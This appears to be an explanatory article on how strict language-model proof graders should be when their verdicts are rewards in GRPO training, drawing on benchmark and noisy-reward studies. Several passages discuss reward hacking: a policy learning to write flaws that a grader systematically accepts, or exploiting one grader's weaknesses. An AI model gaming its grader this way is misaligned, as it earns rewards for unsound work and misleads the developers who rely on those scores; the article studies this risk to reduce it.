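# How strict should a proof grader be when its verdicts train a model?

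## What is a proof grader's strictness, and how does its verdict train a model?

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. Developers use graders to measure how well other models prove theorems and to train those models. In training, the verdict is the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts it to make better-rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

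Strictness is how much a proof has to get right before the grader rewards it. A lax grader rewards proofs with gaps, while a very strict one rejects proofs that most mathematicians would accept. Both mistakes affect what the model being trained learns, because in this phase of training the reward is its only information about whether a proof was good. Most controlled experiments on grading errors used arithmetic, code or logic puzzles, so there is less evidence about proofs than the general literature suggests.

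### Why a proof needs a grader

The usual way to train a model on mathematics is to have a short program, rather than a language model, compare its final answer with the known one and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that a problem asking for a proof may have no final answer to compare.

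Models can be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) cites an early measurement by Petrov and colleagues, in which models near human level on the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, scored below 25% on proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models have since become much better at proofs. By training DeepSeekMath-V2 on graded proofs, Shao and colleagues got it to solve five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with human experts marking the proofs.

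Proof assistants such as Lean can instead check a proof mechanically, provided that someone has written it in a formal language. Even then, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, points out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. Proofs in ordinary prose need a reader, which at the scale of a training run has to be a model.

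### One training step

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives the full recipe for training a small proof-writing model, including how the grader's verdicts are used. Each training step starts with 64 olympiad-style problems. The model writes 16 separate proofs for each problem, 1,024 in all. A second language model, gpt-oss-20b, then gives each proof a whole-number score from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme written for that problem that lists which steps earn points and which faults lose them.

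The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the 16 marks for one problem with each other. Each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. In the basic form of the algorithm, every part of an attempt gets the same advantage. If the grader misses one false line in a forty-line proof, the update reinforces that line along with the thirty-nine sound ones.

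The formula compares each attempt's reward only with the rewards of the other attempts in its group. A proof worth 5 marks therefore gets a negative advantage if the others earn 7, while a proof worth 3 gets a positive one if the others earn 1. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. Qu and colleagues chose their settings partly to avoid them. They tried 4, 8 and 16 attempts per problem, and at 16 only 2–3% of problems had no successful attempt. They also removed problems that the starting model solved at least 70% of the time or failed on every attempt.

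### Two errors, one threshold

When a grader's output comes down to accept or reject, four outcomes are possible.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof is valid** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Proof is flawed** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of flawed proofs that the grader passes. The false-rejection rate is the share of valid proofs that it fails. Youden's index, J, is the acceptance rate on valid proofs minus the acceptance rate on flawed ones, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts valid and flawed proofs equally often has a J of 0, however strict or lenient it is. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, J also determines how fast the model learns when the grader's errors are random.

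Precision, the share of accepted proofs that are valid, depends on the policy as well as the grader. A grader that accepts 80% of valid proofs and 20% of flawed ones has a J of 0.6. On a problem where half of the policy's attempts are valid, its precision is 80%. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in ten is valid, 100 attempts yield 8 valid acceptances and 18 false ones, so precision drops to 31% even though the grader has not changed.

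All these rates depend on what counts as a valid proof, and mathematicians do not always agree on that. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked their expert annotators to separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation that a small correction would fix. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) states that whether a typo or an easily fixed slip should invalidate a proof "depends entirely on subjective criteria". Some apparent false rejections are therefore disagreements about the standard, and a developer cannot measure either error rate without first choosing one.

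Once a standard is set, the acceptance threshold, which is the minimum score or confidence level at which a proof earns its reward, determines how the grader's errors divide between false acceptances and false rejections. Raising the threshold can only remove proofs from the accepted set. Removing flawed proofs lowers the false-acceptance rate, while removing valid ones raises the false-rejection rate. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effects. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once because it doesn't change the order in which the grader ranks the proofs.

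Kong and colleagues trained a proof grader on expert annotations, then tightened its acceptance rule so that a proof passed only if eight independent checks all accepted it. The stricter rule lowered the false-acceptance rate from 23.0% to 15.0% and raised the false-rejection rate from 18.6% to 20.6%. The tradeoff looks favorable, but the test set held only 94 proofs, and the rise in false rejections amounts to fewer than two of them. Training had lowered both error rates, which changing the acceptance threshold alone cannot do. The original model accepted 48.4% of flawed proofs and rejected 23.9% of valid ones.

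### Wording, pass marks and deductions

A developer can make a grader stricter by rewriting its instructions, raising the pass mark, or taking more marks off for gaps. These changes affect the reward differently, though people tend to call all of them "strict grading".

In published prompts, a few words can greatly change how strictly the grader is told to mark. Hao and colleagues instruct their grader to fail a proof for "Any unjustified logical leap or gap in reasoning". For calculation problems they use a milder prompt, which says to "Allow minor computational slips" provided that the method and the final answer are right. Those prompts serve different tasks, but Qu and colleagues print two versions of one prompt for the same task. The standard version calls the marking scheme "advisory guidance, not a script", while the strict version says "You must follow this scheme". The strict version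 is inconsistent, because it still tells the grader to give equivalent credit to a different but valid method. A prompt's tone is a poor guide to how severe the grading will be, so severity should be measured on proofs with known marks.

The pass mark applies after grading, so it changes what a proof earns without changing the grader's assessment. Shao and colleagues' grader gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally correct one with omitted details or minor errors, and 0 to one with fatal errors or severe omissions. They use this score directly, so a sound proof with a few missing details earns half of the available proof score. A pass mark of 1 would give that proof nothing, while a pass mark of 0.5 would give it as much as a flawless one.

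A grader can deduct marks for a gap without failing the whole proof. One problem in Qu and colleagues' collection defines a sequence in which each term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a constant, and asks for a proof that the sequence eventually repeats. The marking scheme gives 4 of its 7 marks for showing that the sequence stays bounded and 2 for deducing that it repeats. A proof that establishes the bound but never says that a bounded sequence of whole numbers must revisit some value can get at most 5. Another scheme, for a geometry problem, caps a proof at 3 if it assumes the key relation between two points without proving it, even if everything afterwards is correct. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), on which Qu and colleagues modelled their schemes, lists problem-specific marking schemes among the features of a dependable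 grader, along with using a strong underlying model and combining several gradings.

### What happens to four proofs

Suppose the policy writes four proofs of one problem and the grader gives them 6, 5, 5 and 2 out of 7. The average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The table shows the advantages that result from several ways of turning these marks into rewards.

| Rule | Rewards | Advantages |
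|---|---|---|
| Marks used as they are | 6, 5, 5, 2 | +1.00, +0.33, +0.33, −1.67 |
| One mark off every proof | 5, 4, 4, 1 | +1.00, +0.33, +0.33, −1.67 |
| Pass mark of 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Pass mark of 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Pass mark of 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Taking one mark off every proof in a group has no effect on training, because the group's average also falls by one and the differences between marks stay the same. When Qu and colleagues chose a grader, they therefore subtracted each problem's average before comparing candidate graders with human markers, reasoning that constant shifts between graders do not affect GRPO. By that measure, the strict wording came closer to the human marks than the standard one, with an average discrepancy of 1.21 marks against 1.43 over 438 solutions. This shows that strict wording helped the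 grader tell better attempts from worse ones, but not whether its marks were too low overall, because subtracting the averages removes that information.

The effect of a pass mark does not cancel out. With a pass mark of 5, three proofs pass, and the update encourages the two with 5 marks as strongly as the one with 6. With a pass mark of 6, the two proofs with 5 marks fail, and the update discourages them as strongly as the one with 2. The model learns nothing from the group if the pass mark is 7, because no proof passes, or if it is 2, because all four do.

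The cancellation also has practical limits. If the marks are then converted to pass or fail, taking one mark off every proof has the same effect as raising the pass mark by one. With a pass mark of 6, the reduced marks 5, 4, 4 and 1 all fail. Marks cannot go below zero, so a harsh grader can give the weakest attempts the same zero and lose the differences between them. A deduction for a gap is uniform only if every attempt has the gap. When one proof omits a step that the other three supply, the deduction lowers that proof relative to the group, as the developer wants. When all four omit the step and lose the same number of marks, their advantages do not change, so the policy receives no penalty for the omission.

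Suppose that the proof that scored 6 and one of the proofs that scored 5 are valid, and the other two are flawed. A pass mark of 5 produces one false acceptance and no false rejections, so precision is two thirds. A pass mark of 6 produces one false rejection and no false acceptances, so precision is perfect. J is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them, although the first reinforces a flawed proof and the second discourages a valid one.

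### Random and systematic errors

Error rates measure how often a grader is wrong, but not which proofs it misjudges. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the proof is valid. An experimenter can create such errors by randomly flipping one verdict in ten. A flawed proof sometimes earns a reward this way, but the next proof with the same flaw probably will not, so the policy has no consistent pattern to learn.

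A systematic error depends on some property of the proof. Kong and colleagues found one when they tested GPT-5.5 as a grader at its highest reasoning setting. When it rejected a valid proof, the cause was nearly always over-strict marking. It frequently treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as substantive errors. A policy trained against such a grader could learn to avoid the penalty by writing out every routine step. Systematic false acceptances are more worrying, because the policy could learn to produce a flaw that the grader rewards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the equivalent in programming, where a test suite that misses a particular bug rewards that wrong program every time the policy produces it, so the error does not average out over training as random errors do.

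Real proof graders probably make both kinds of error. The same model can pass a proof on one reading and fail it on the next, which looks random, but these disagreements are concentrated on certain proofs. Kong and colleagues used this to select proofs for their benchmark, keeping plausible ones on which repeated checks disagreed. Repeated grading reduces random error but does much less to correct a weakness that the readings share. Different models also share many weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine frontier language models acting as judges amount to about two independent votes.

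## How often do current graders accept flawed proofs or reject valid ones?

Kong and colleagues report their grader's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates separately. Many comparisons of graders with human experts instead measure how far the grader's mark is from the expert's on the 0-to-7 olympiad scale. The average error is the mean size of this difference, regardless of direction. The bias is the mean of the grader's mark minus the expert's, so a positive bias means the grader is too generous on average.

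Neither figure converts directly into a false-acceptance or false-rejection rate. With a pass mark of 6, a grader that gives 6 to a proof worth 5 makes a false acceptance despite being only one mark out, while a grader that gives 4 to a worthless proof is four marks out but makes no false acceptance. The marks do show that most graders tend to be generous, especially weaker models and graders without a marking scheme, though there are clear exceptions.

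### Marks against expert marks

ProofBench, the dataset behind *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, contains 435 proofs of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Experts with olympiad or Putnam experience marked the proofs, using a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted for each problem. Two experts separately marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time. The experts could consult an AI-generated judgment of each proof, which may have moved some of their marks closer to a model's.

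The researchers then had six models grade the same proofs, with and without a marking scheme and a correct reference proof.

| Grader | Average error with both aids | Bias with both aids | Average error with neither | Bias with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | +0.30 | 1.71 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | +0.63 | 2.11 | +1.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | +0.73 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
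| o4-mini | 1.37 | +0.76 | 1.91 | +1.57 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | +1.82 | 3.00 | +2.61 |

With neither aid, all six graders were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 marks out of 7. With both aids, five were still too generous and o3 was close to neutral. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these error sizes may be out of date.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Without the aids, o3 over-marked weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2) by 1.7 marks on average, but it gave strong proofs (5 to 7) 0.8 marks less than it did with the aids. When a pass mark applies, compressing marks towards the middle in this way can cause both false acceptances and false rejections. On one Putnam problem, o3 gave a proof 7 without the aids and described it as essentially correct. With the aids, it gave the same proof 1 because it identified that an inequality the proof relied on fails for some values.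 The researchers read the 20 proofs for which o3's marks with and without the aids differed most, and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

The marking scheme accounts for most of the improvement. Five of the six graders were slightly more accurate with the scheme alone than with both the scheme and the reference proof, and all six gave higher marks when they had both. We can't attribute these differences to the reference proof alone, because the scheme-only prompt tells the grader to follow the scheme exactly, while the prompt with both calls the scheme advisory.

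### What the best of these graders got wrong

The ProofBench researchers used these results to build ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median mark. Its average error is 0.93, its bias is almost zero, and it comes within one mark of the experts on 77.7% of proofs. It grades 10.8% of proofs more than one mark too high and 12.2% more than one mark too low. These are percentages of all proofs, valid and flawed, so they are not false-acceptance and false-rejection rates.

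The researchers also read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' mark by two or more. ProofGrader tended to give too high a mark to proofs whose sections and lemmas resembled the marking scheme, even when the central claim was false. It also gave credit for elaborate methods without checking the conditions under which they work, and it sometimes treated a fatal error as a missing explanation. One DeepSeek-R1 proof fails because it depends on a function never being negative, when the function does take negative values. A grader can mistake that false claim for a true one that needs a little more justification.

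Some of the proofs that ProofGrader marked too low began with a wrong approach, abandoned it and then gave a correct argument. Human experts marked only the final argument, while ProofGrader also counted the early mistakes and sometimes gave almost no marks. In other cases it penalized one flaw twice, or rejected everything that followed a trivial slip. For example, after o3 mislabeled a point in an otherwise sound coordinate proof, ProofGrader treated all the later angle relations as unjustified.

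Most of these errors are systematic, so taking the median of five runs lowered the average error only from 0.98, for a typical single run, to 0.93.

ProofGrader did better at choosing the best of several proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader ranked highest averaged 4.14 out of 7. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Choices by an o3 grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect", and so couldn't rank the proofs it accepted, averaged 2.48.

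The result is encouraging for GRPO, which also compares attempts at the same problem. It is little help in setting a pass mark, because a grader that took two marks off every proof would usually make the same choices. Picking a winner also tests only the top of the ranking, whereas GRPO uses every attempt's mark. The researchers have not yet trained a policy with ProofGrader.

### Proofs with planted errors

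In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors designed to lower the mark by a particular amount. This let them choose the mistakes, whereas a dataset of model-written proofs contains whatever mistakes the models made. Two experts marked each of the 48 resulting proofs.

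They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. The two experts had a kappa of 0.76. None of the 14 models the researchers tested on these proofs reached 0.70, even with a marking scheme and a reference solution. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

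For four of the models, the researchers compared a single reading of each proof with their own method, MABGrader. It prompts the model to argue for each of the eight possible marks, then has the same model judge how fair the arguments are. It spends more of its 16 rounds on marks that look promising or that it has examined less.

| Grader | Agreement, single reading | Bias, single reading | Agreement, MABGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
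|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

When the models graded each proof once, three of the four were too generous by more than a mark on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too harsh. Grading each proof 16 times and taking the most common mark hardly changed any model's bias. MABGrader also hardly changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's bias, but it greatly changed the other three and made Qwen3.5-27B harsh instead of generous. It nearly removed Kimi K2.5's bias, but that model still agreed poorly with the experts. A grader adjusted until its marks are right on average could therefore still often misjudge individual proofs.

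The scheme and reference made o3 less generous, but they made Qwen3.5-27B more generous when Ospanov and colleagues ran it with its reasoning mode switched off. It over-marked by 1.5 with these aids and under-marked by 3.4 without them. Its agreement without them was slightly worse than chance, so the harshness was not a sign of more careful reading. Knowing which model is grading is therefore not enough to predict whether it will mark too high or too low.

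This evidence covers only six problems and 48 proofs. Proofs with planted errors may also be unusually hard to grade, because most of the surrounding argument comes from a correct solution. A weak policy makes many cruder mistakes than these, though a strong policy might make few.

### Accept-or-reject verdicts

Other researchers ask graders for a verdict instead of a mark. They could then easily report how often graders accept flawed proofs and how often they reject valid ones, but they usually emphasize accuracy, which combines the two errors. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained graders on more than 20,000 proofs and tested them on 238 others, of which human annotators had judged 141 valid and 97 flawed. GPT-5-mini gave the right verdict on 74.6% of the test proofs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 74.5%. The largest trained grader, with 32 billion parameters, improved from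 72.5% before training to 82.4% after.

A grader that accepted every proof would score 59% on this set. An accuracy of 82.4% corresponds to about 42 wrong verdicts. If all of them were false acceptances, the grader would accept 43% of flawed proofs and reject no valid ones. If all were false rejections, it would reject 30% of valid proofs and accept no flawed ones. The errors are presumably a mix of both, but the accuracy figure is consistent with either extreme, and the two graders would have very different effects on a policy trained on their verdicts.

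Yang and colleagues report that graders are often permissive at the start of training, accepting a proof rather than finding its decisive error. Training can make this worse. An acceptance takes few words, while a rejection has to locate the flaw, and the usual GRPO formula gives each word of a short response more weight than each word of a long one. The update therefore strongly reinforces a hasty acceptance that happens to be right. Yang and colleagues changed the weighting to reduce this effect.

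Their training labels also deserve some caution. They kept a proof only if five judgments by three language models were unanimous, then had people check samples from each batch. In the batches they accepted, the labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. The training data therefore excludes proofs that received conflicting judgments, which are probably among the hardest to grade, though the test set includes such proofs.

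Graders reach similar accuracies on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues had people label as correct or incorrect. Yang and colleagues list o3 at 83.1% and their own 8-billion-parameter grader at 75.7%, up from 70.8% before training. Ospanov and colleagues cite the same corpus for human agreement of about 90.4% on yes/no verdicts, so o3 is roughly seven percentage points below human consistency. Luong and colleagues paired another benchmark for proof graders, IMO-GradingBench, with a grading system called ProofAutoGrader. When Ospanov and colleagues tried that system's prompt on their planted errors, all four models in the table above agreed less with the experts than they did under ProofGrader's prompt.

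### Does a stricter prompt grade better?

The most direct test of strict wording comes from the development of QED-Nano, the 4-billion-parameter proof writer whose training recipe appeared in the previous section. Qu and colleagues tried the two ProofBench prompts already described and three others on the same grader, gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the errors of all five prompts on the 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems, again after subtracting each problem's average.

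| Prompt | Main instruction | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | Follow the scheme exactly and punish skipped steps | 1.57 |
| Simple | Compare the proof with the scheme | 1.56 |
| ProofBench, ordinary | Treat the scheme as advice | 1.43 |
| GIMO | Sort faults into critical errors and gaps in justification | 1.36 |
| ProofBench, strict | Follow the scheme when awarding points | 1.21 |

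The strict ProofBench prompt had the lowest error of the five, but its severe tone cannot be the explanation, because the Open Proof Corpus prompt is harsher and had the highest error. That prompt includes the warning that "LLMs often bluff" and the instruction to "Be very careful and strict".

Besides making the scheme compulsory, the strict ProofBench prompt changes the rule on omitted steps. The ordinary prompt instructs the grader "do not auto-penalize" when a proof omits a step that its own method does not need, while the strict prompt instructs it to "auto-penalize for omitting a rubric step". The strict prompt also drops a sentence telling the grader not to deduct marks merely because a proof uses different lemmas or a correct shortcut.

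The strict prompt that Qu and colleagues print still gives credit for other valid methods and refers to the marking scheme as an "Advisory mapping", although they describe the prompt as rejecting solutions that deviate from the scheme. It also tells the grader, in a single sentence, to penalize omitted steps and to apply deductions only when the underlying problem occurs in the proof. A grader could resolve these contradictions in several ways, so the result does not establish that rigid adherence to a scheme improves grading.

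The ProofBench researchers also tested a strict prompt, with less favorable results. It lowered the marks from o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 0.3 to 0.4 on average. This made o4-mini and Gemini more accurate, because they had been too generous, but it made o3 less accurate, because o3 had no bias to correct. All three were worse at ranking proofs of the same problem under the strict prompt than under the ordinary one, which could matter more for GRPO than the gain in accuracy.

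Differences between the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. The strict prompt in the ProofBench experiment lacks the instructions about alternative methods that Qu and colleagues' version keeps. The grading models also differed, and ProofBench has only three proofs per problem to rank, compared with about 20 in the other test. The safest conclusion is that strict wording helped one small grader on one set of solutions.

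Qu and colleagues ran a second test on problems from their training collection, with proofs by their starting model and a larger one. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reference marks, so the test measures agreement with another model and cannot detect mistakes that both graders make. Adding a reference proof made gpt-oss-20b slightly worse, raising its error from 1.19 to 1.26, and they left the reference out. They compared the prompts only as graders and did not train a policy under each one to see which produced better proofs. They mention gradually tighter penalties only as future work.

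### A human check of the trained model's proofs

After training, an experienced evaluator from the QED-Nano team read a sample of the model's proofs and compared the human marks with the automated ones. Qu and colleagues report that the marks agreed on most problems, though the automated grader occasionally gave slightly higher ones. They also report no clear evidence of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a grader's weaknesses to earn marks its work does not deserve.

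Qu and colleagues single out one large disagreement, on Problem 2 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the grader gave 7 to a proof that the human gave 0. The proof replaces the geometry with pages of algebra and skips some of the hardest steps, at one point calling a simplification straightforward though lengthy. It also uses the same letter for a point and a constant, and later treats the square of the constant as the constant itself. They do not regard this as deliberate exploitation, because other models often tried the same approach.

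The published comments cover 14 problems, each with one proof by the model alone and one by a version that revises its work over several rounds. The human evaluator considers the automated grader or its marking scheme too lenient in nine of these 28 cases and never calls either too harsh. The evaluator scored 17 of the proofs below 6, but the grader scored at least two of those 17 at 6 or higher, so a pass mark of 6 would have accepted them. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the leniency it shows agrees with most of the ProofBench results.

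A more basic limitation is that the audit checked marks from Gemini 3 Pro, which Qu and colleagues used to evaluate the finished model, while the rewards in training came from gpt-oss-20b. A policy trained against gpt-oss-20b would learn to exploit that grader's weaknesses, and checking Gemini's marks would reveal this only where the two graders share a weakness. The audit was also not fully independent, because the evaluator trusted the automated grader's verdict that one long coordinate proof was correct.

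### Why a measured error rate may not last

Developers usually measure a grader's errors on a fixed set of proofs, but the proofs it grades during training keep changing. The ProofBench researchers found that ProofGrader's average error was 0.93 on proofs by three strong models but only 0.43 on proofs by two small ones. About 70% of the small models' proofs deserved no credit, and such proofs are easy to grade. A model may produce many of these proofs early in training and fewer as it improves.

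Even among strong models, a grader's bias depends on which model wrote the proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 marks too many on average, but was almost unbiased on o3's. o3 marked its own proofs slightly too low and Gemini's slightly too high. A bias measured on one model's proofs can therefore differ in size, and even in direction, from the bias on another's.

A grader's false-acceptance rate can also change with the mix of flaws, even if the grader itself stays the same. Suppose a grader passes 5% of proofs with obvious flaws and 60% of proofs with subtle ones. If 90% of the policy's flawed proofs have obvious flaws, the grader passes 10.5% of flawed proofs overall. If training reduces that share to 40%, the grader passes 38%. Ordinary improvement would produce some of this shift, because a better mathematician makes subtler mistakes. GRPO adds to the shift by reinforcing flawed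 proofs that pass and discouraging those that fail, so false acceptance can rise as training goes on.

The false-rejection rate can also change. QED-Nano's evaluator noted a strong preference for computation in geometry and described one calculation-heavy proof about polynomials as correct but tedious. If a grader tends to reject long calculations that it cannot check, its false-rejection rate will depend on how often the policy writes them, and a test set of short, elegant proofs would not reveal this.

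## What do random grading errors do to learning, and can they be corrected?

Random errors, whose probability depends only on whether a proof is valid, are the easiest to analyze. Real proof graders make systematic errors too, but the random case shows exactly how the rates of accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones affect the reward. Several research groups have tested the theory by deliberately corrupting rewards. They trained models on short programs, arithmetic and other non-proof problems where a reliable checker could supply the true reward for comparison.

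### How errors shrink the signal

Let a be the false-acceptance rate and b the false-rejection rate, and give a valid proof a true reward of 1 and a flawed proof a true reward of 0. The grader accepts a valid proof with probability 1 − b, so valid proofs earn 1 − b on average. Flawed proofs earn a on average. One formula covers both:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, valid proofs earn 0.8 on average and flawed ones 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. The constant a raises both averages equally, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. This leaves the true difference between valid and flawed proofs, multiplied by J.

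The error rates that Kong and colleagues measured on proofs give a J of 0.28 for their original model, 0.58 after they trained it as a grader, and 0.64 when they also required eight checks to agree. If those errors were random, training the grader would have doubled the strength of the signal, and the stricter rule would have increased it by about another 10%.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but this does not undo the shrinkage caused by random errors, because each verdict is still 0 or 1 and the rewards in a group stay about as spread out as before. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) argues that the division does undo it, leaving only the extra scatter of individual verdicts as a problem. That would be right for a grader that reduced every reward by 30%, but not for one that makes random errors.

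*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, after the division, the average advantage of valid attempts exceeds that of flawed attempts by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, errors included. On a problem where half of the attempts are valid, the gap is 2 with a perfect grader and 1.41 with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so the division offsets almost none of the 30% loss.

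### Slower learning or worse learning?

Rad and colleagues use this gap to follow a policy through training. They treat each problem as a contest between good and bad kinds of attempt, in which GRPO makes above-average kinds more common, much as natural selection does. If p is the share of attempts that are flawed and η is the learning rate, then:

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

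Every quantity on the right except J is positive as long as the policy produces both valid and flawed attempts, so the sign of J determines whether the flawed share falls or rises. When J is positive, the flawed share falls towards zero. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. When J is negative, the grader passes flawed attempts more often than valid ones, and training increases the flawed share until the policy produces only flawed attempts.

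The size of J affects only how fast this happens, a result Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". According to the equation, a grader with a J of 0.2 eventually produces the same perfect policy as one with a J of 1.

The difference in speed can be large, however. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the equation implies that cutting the flawed share from 50% to 10% takes about 1.7 times as long as with a perfect grader, and cutting it to 1% takes about 3.3 times as long. Late in training, a perfect grader gives almost every attempt the same reward, so σ is small, and dividing by it gives the rare flawed proof a large negative advantage. A grader that randomly fails a fifth of valid proofs keeps σ high, so a flawed proof gets a smaller negative advantage.

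The result depends on several assumptions:

- The grader's errors are random.
- The policy already produces a valid attempt occasionally, because GRPO cannot reinforce something that never appears.
- Training follows the average update, ignoring luck in which attempts the policy happens to write.
- The equation leaves out two common brakes on training: clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty for straying from the starting model.
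- J stays positive, and training continues for as long as it takes.

The equation also applies to each problem separately, so learning on a problem depends on the grader's J for that problem. A proof grader could have a J of 0.6 across a collection but a negative J on a few problems. This could happen, for example, where the marking scheme expects a standard argument that contains a subtle gap and the valid proofs use an unusual method. The policy would get worse on those problems while its average score improved.

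To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs, and corrupted its rewards to produce different values of J. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. But the runs lasted only two passes through the training data, and the noisy runs did not catch up in that time. Slower learning therefore means a weaker model for a developer with a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards and 14.6 or 16.0 with a J of 0.3, depending on which error was more common.

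### How much random error can training absorb?

The most detailed measurements come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and rewarded each program according to the share of tests it passed. The model made 16 attempts at a problem each time it came up. In their main experiment, they swapped passes and failures on every test for a randomly chosen fraction of these groups of attempts, choosing again each time a problem came up. They then evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems, using the true test results.

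Each run's score is the average of two evaluations late in training. The clean runs averaged 0.890. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average loss was less than 1 percentage point, and at 30% it was 2.0 points. These averages come from a few runs each, and the uncertainty is larger than the losses. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 5%, it is wider, from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7. The intervals account for variation between training runs, but not for the choice of the 90 test problems.

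Each run's best score shows where this tolerance ends. These scores are somewhat flattering, because they pick out the best moment in a run.

| Groups inverted | Average best score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

At a 50% error rate, the test results carry no information on average, but the model improved from its starting score of 0.487. Plesner and colleagues had left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for failing to put the program in a code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

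A smaller check used multiple-choice science questions and a different training algorithm. The model scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training, 0.604 with 5% of groups inverted and 0.603 with 30% inverted. Each setting was run only once, so this is only weak evidence that the tolerance extends beyond programming.

Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey give less consistent results. Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they inverted 30%, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Restoring clipping, which they had left out, recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the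 training setup explains part of the loss.

Hou measured the effect of random grading errors by training a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. With 10% of verdicts inverted at random, one run achieved 91% of the improvement from training without inverted verdicts and another achieved 106%, so there was no measurable loss. With 30% inverted, two runs achieved 61% and 83% of the improvement on a different set of questions.

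The same errors did more harm when Hou used the checker to choose the best of 32 answers by an untrained model. A perfect checker raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. Accuracy reached only 53.1% with 10% of verdicts inverted, and 28.7% with 30% inverted. Training averages chance errors over thousands of verdicts, but one wrong answer that passes by chance can spoil a single choice. A proof grader could therefore be poor at choosing the best answer and still be useful for training, provided its errors are random.

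### Errors that strike one attempt or all of them

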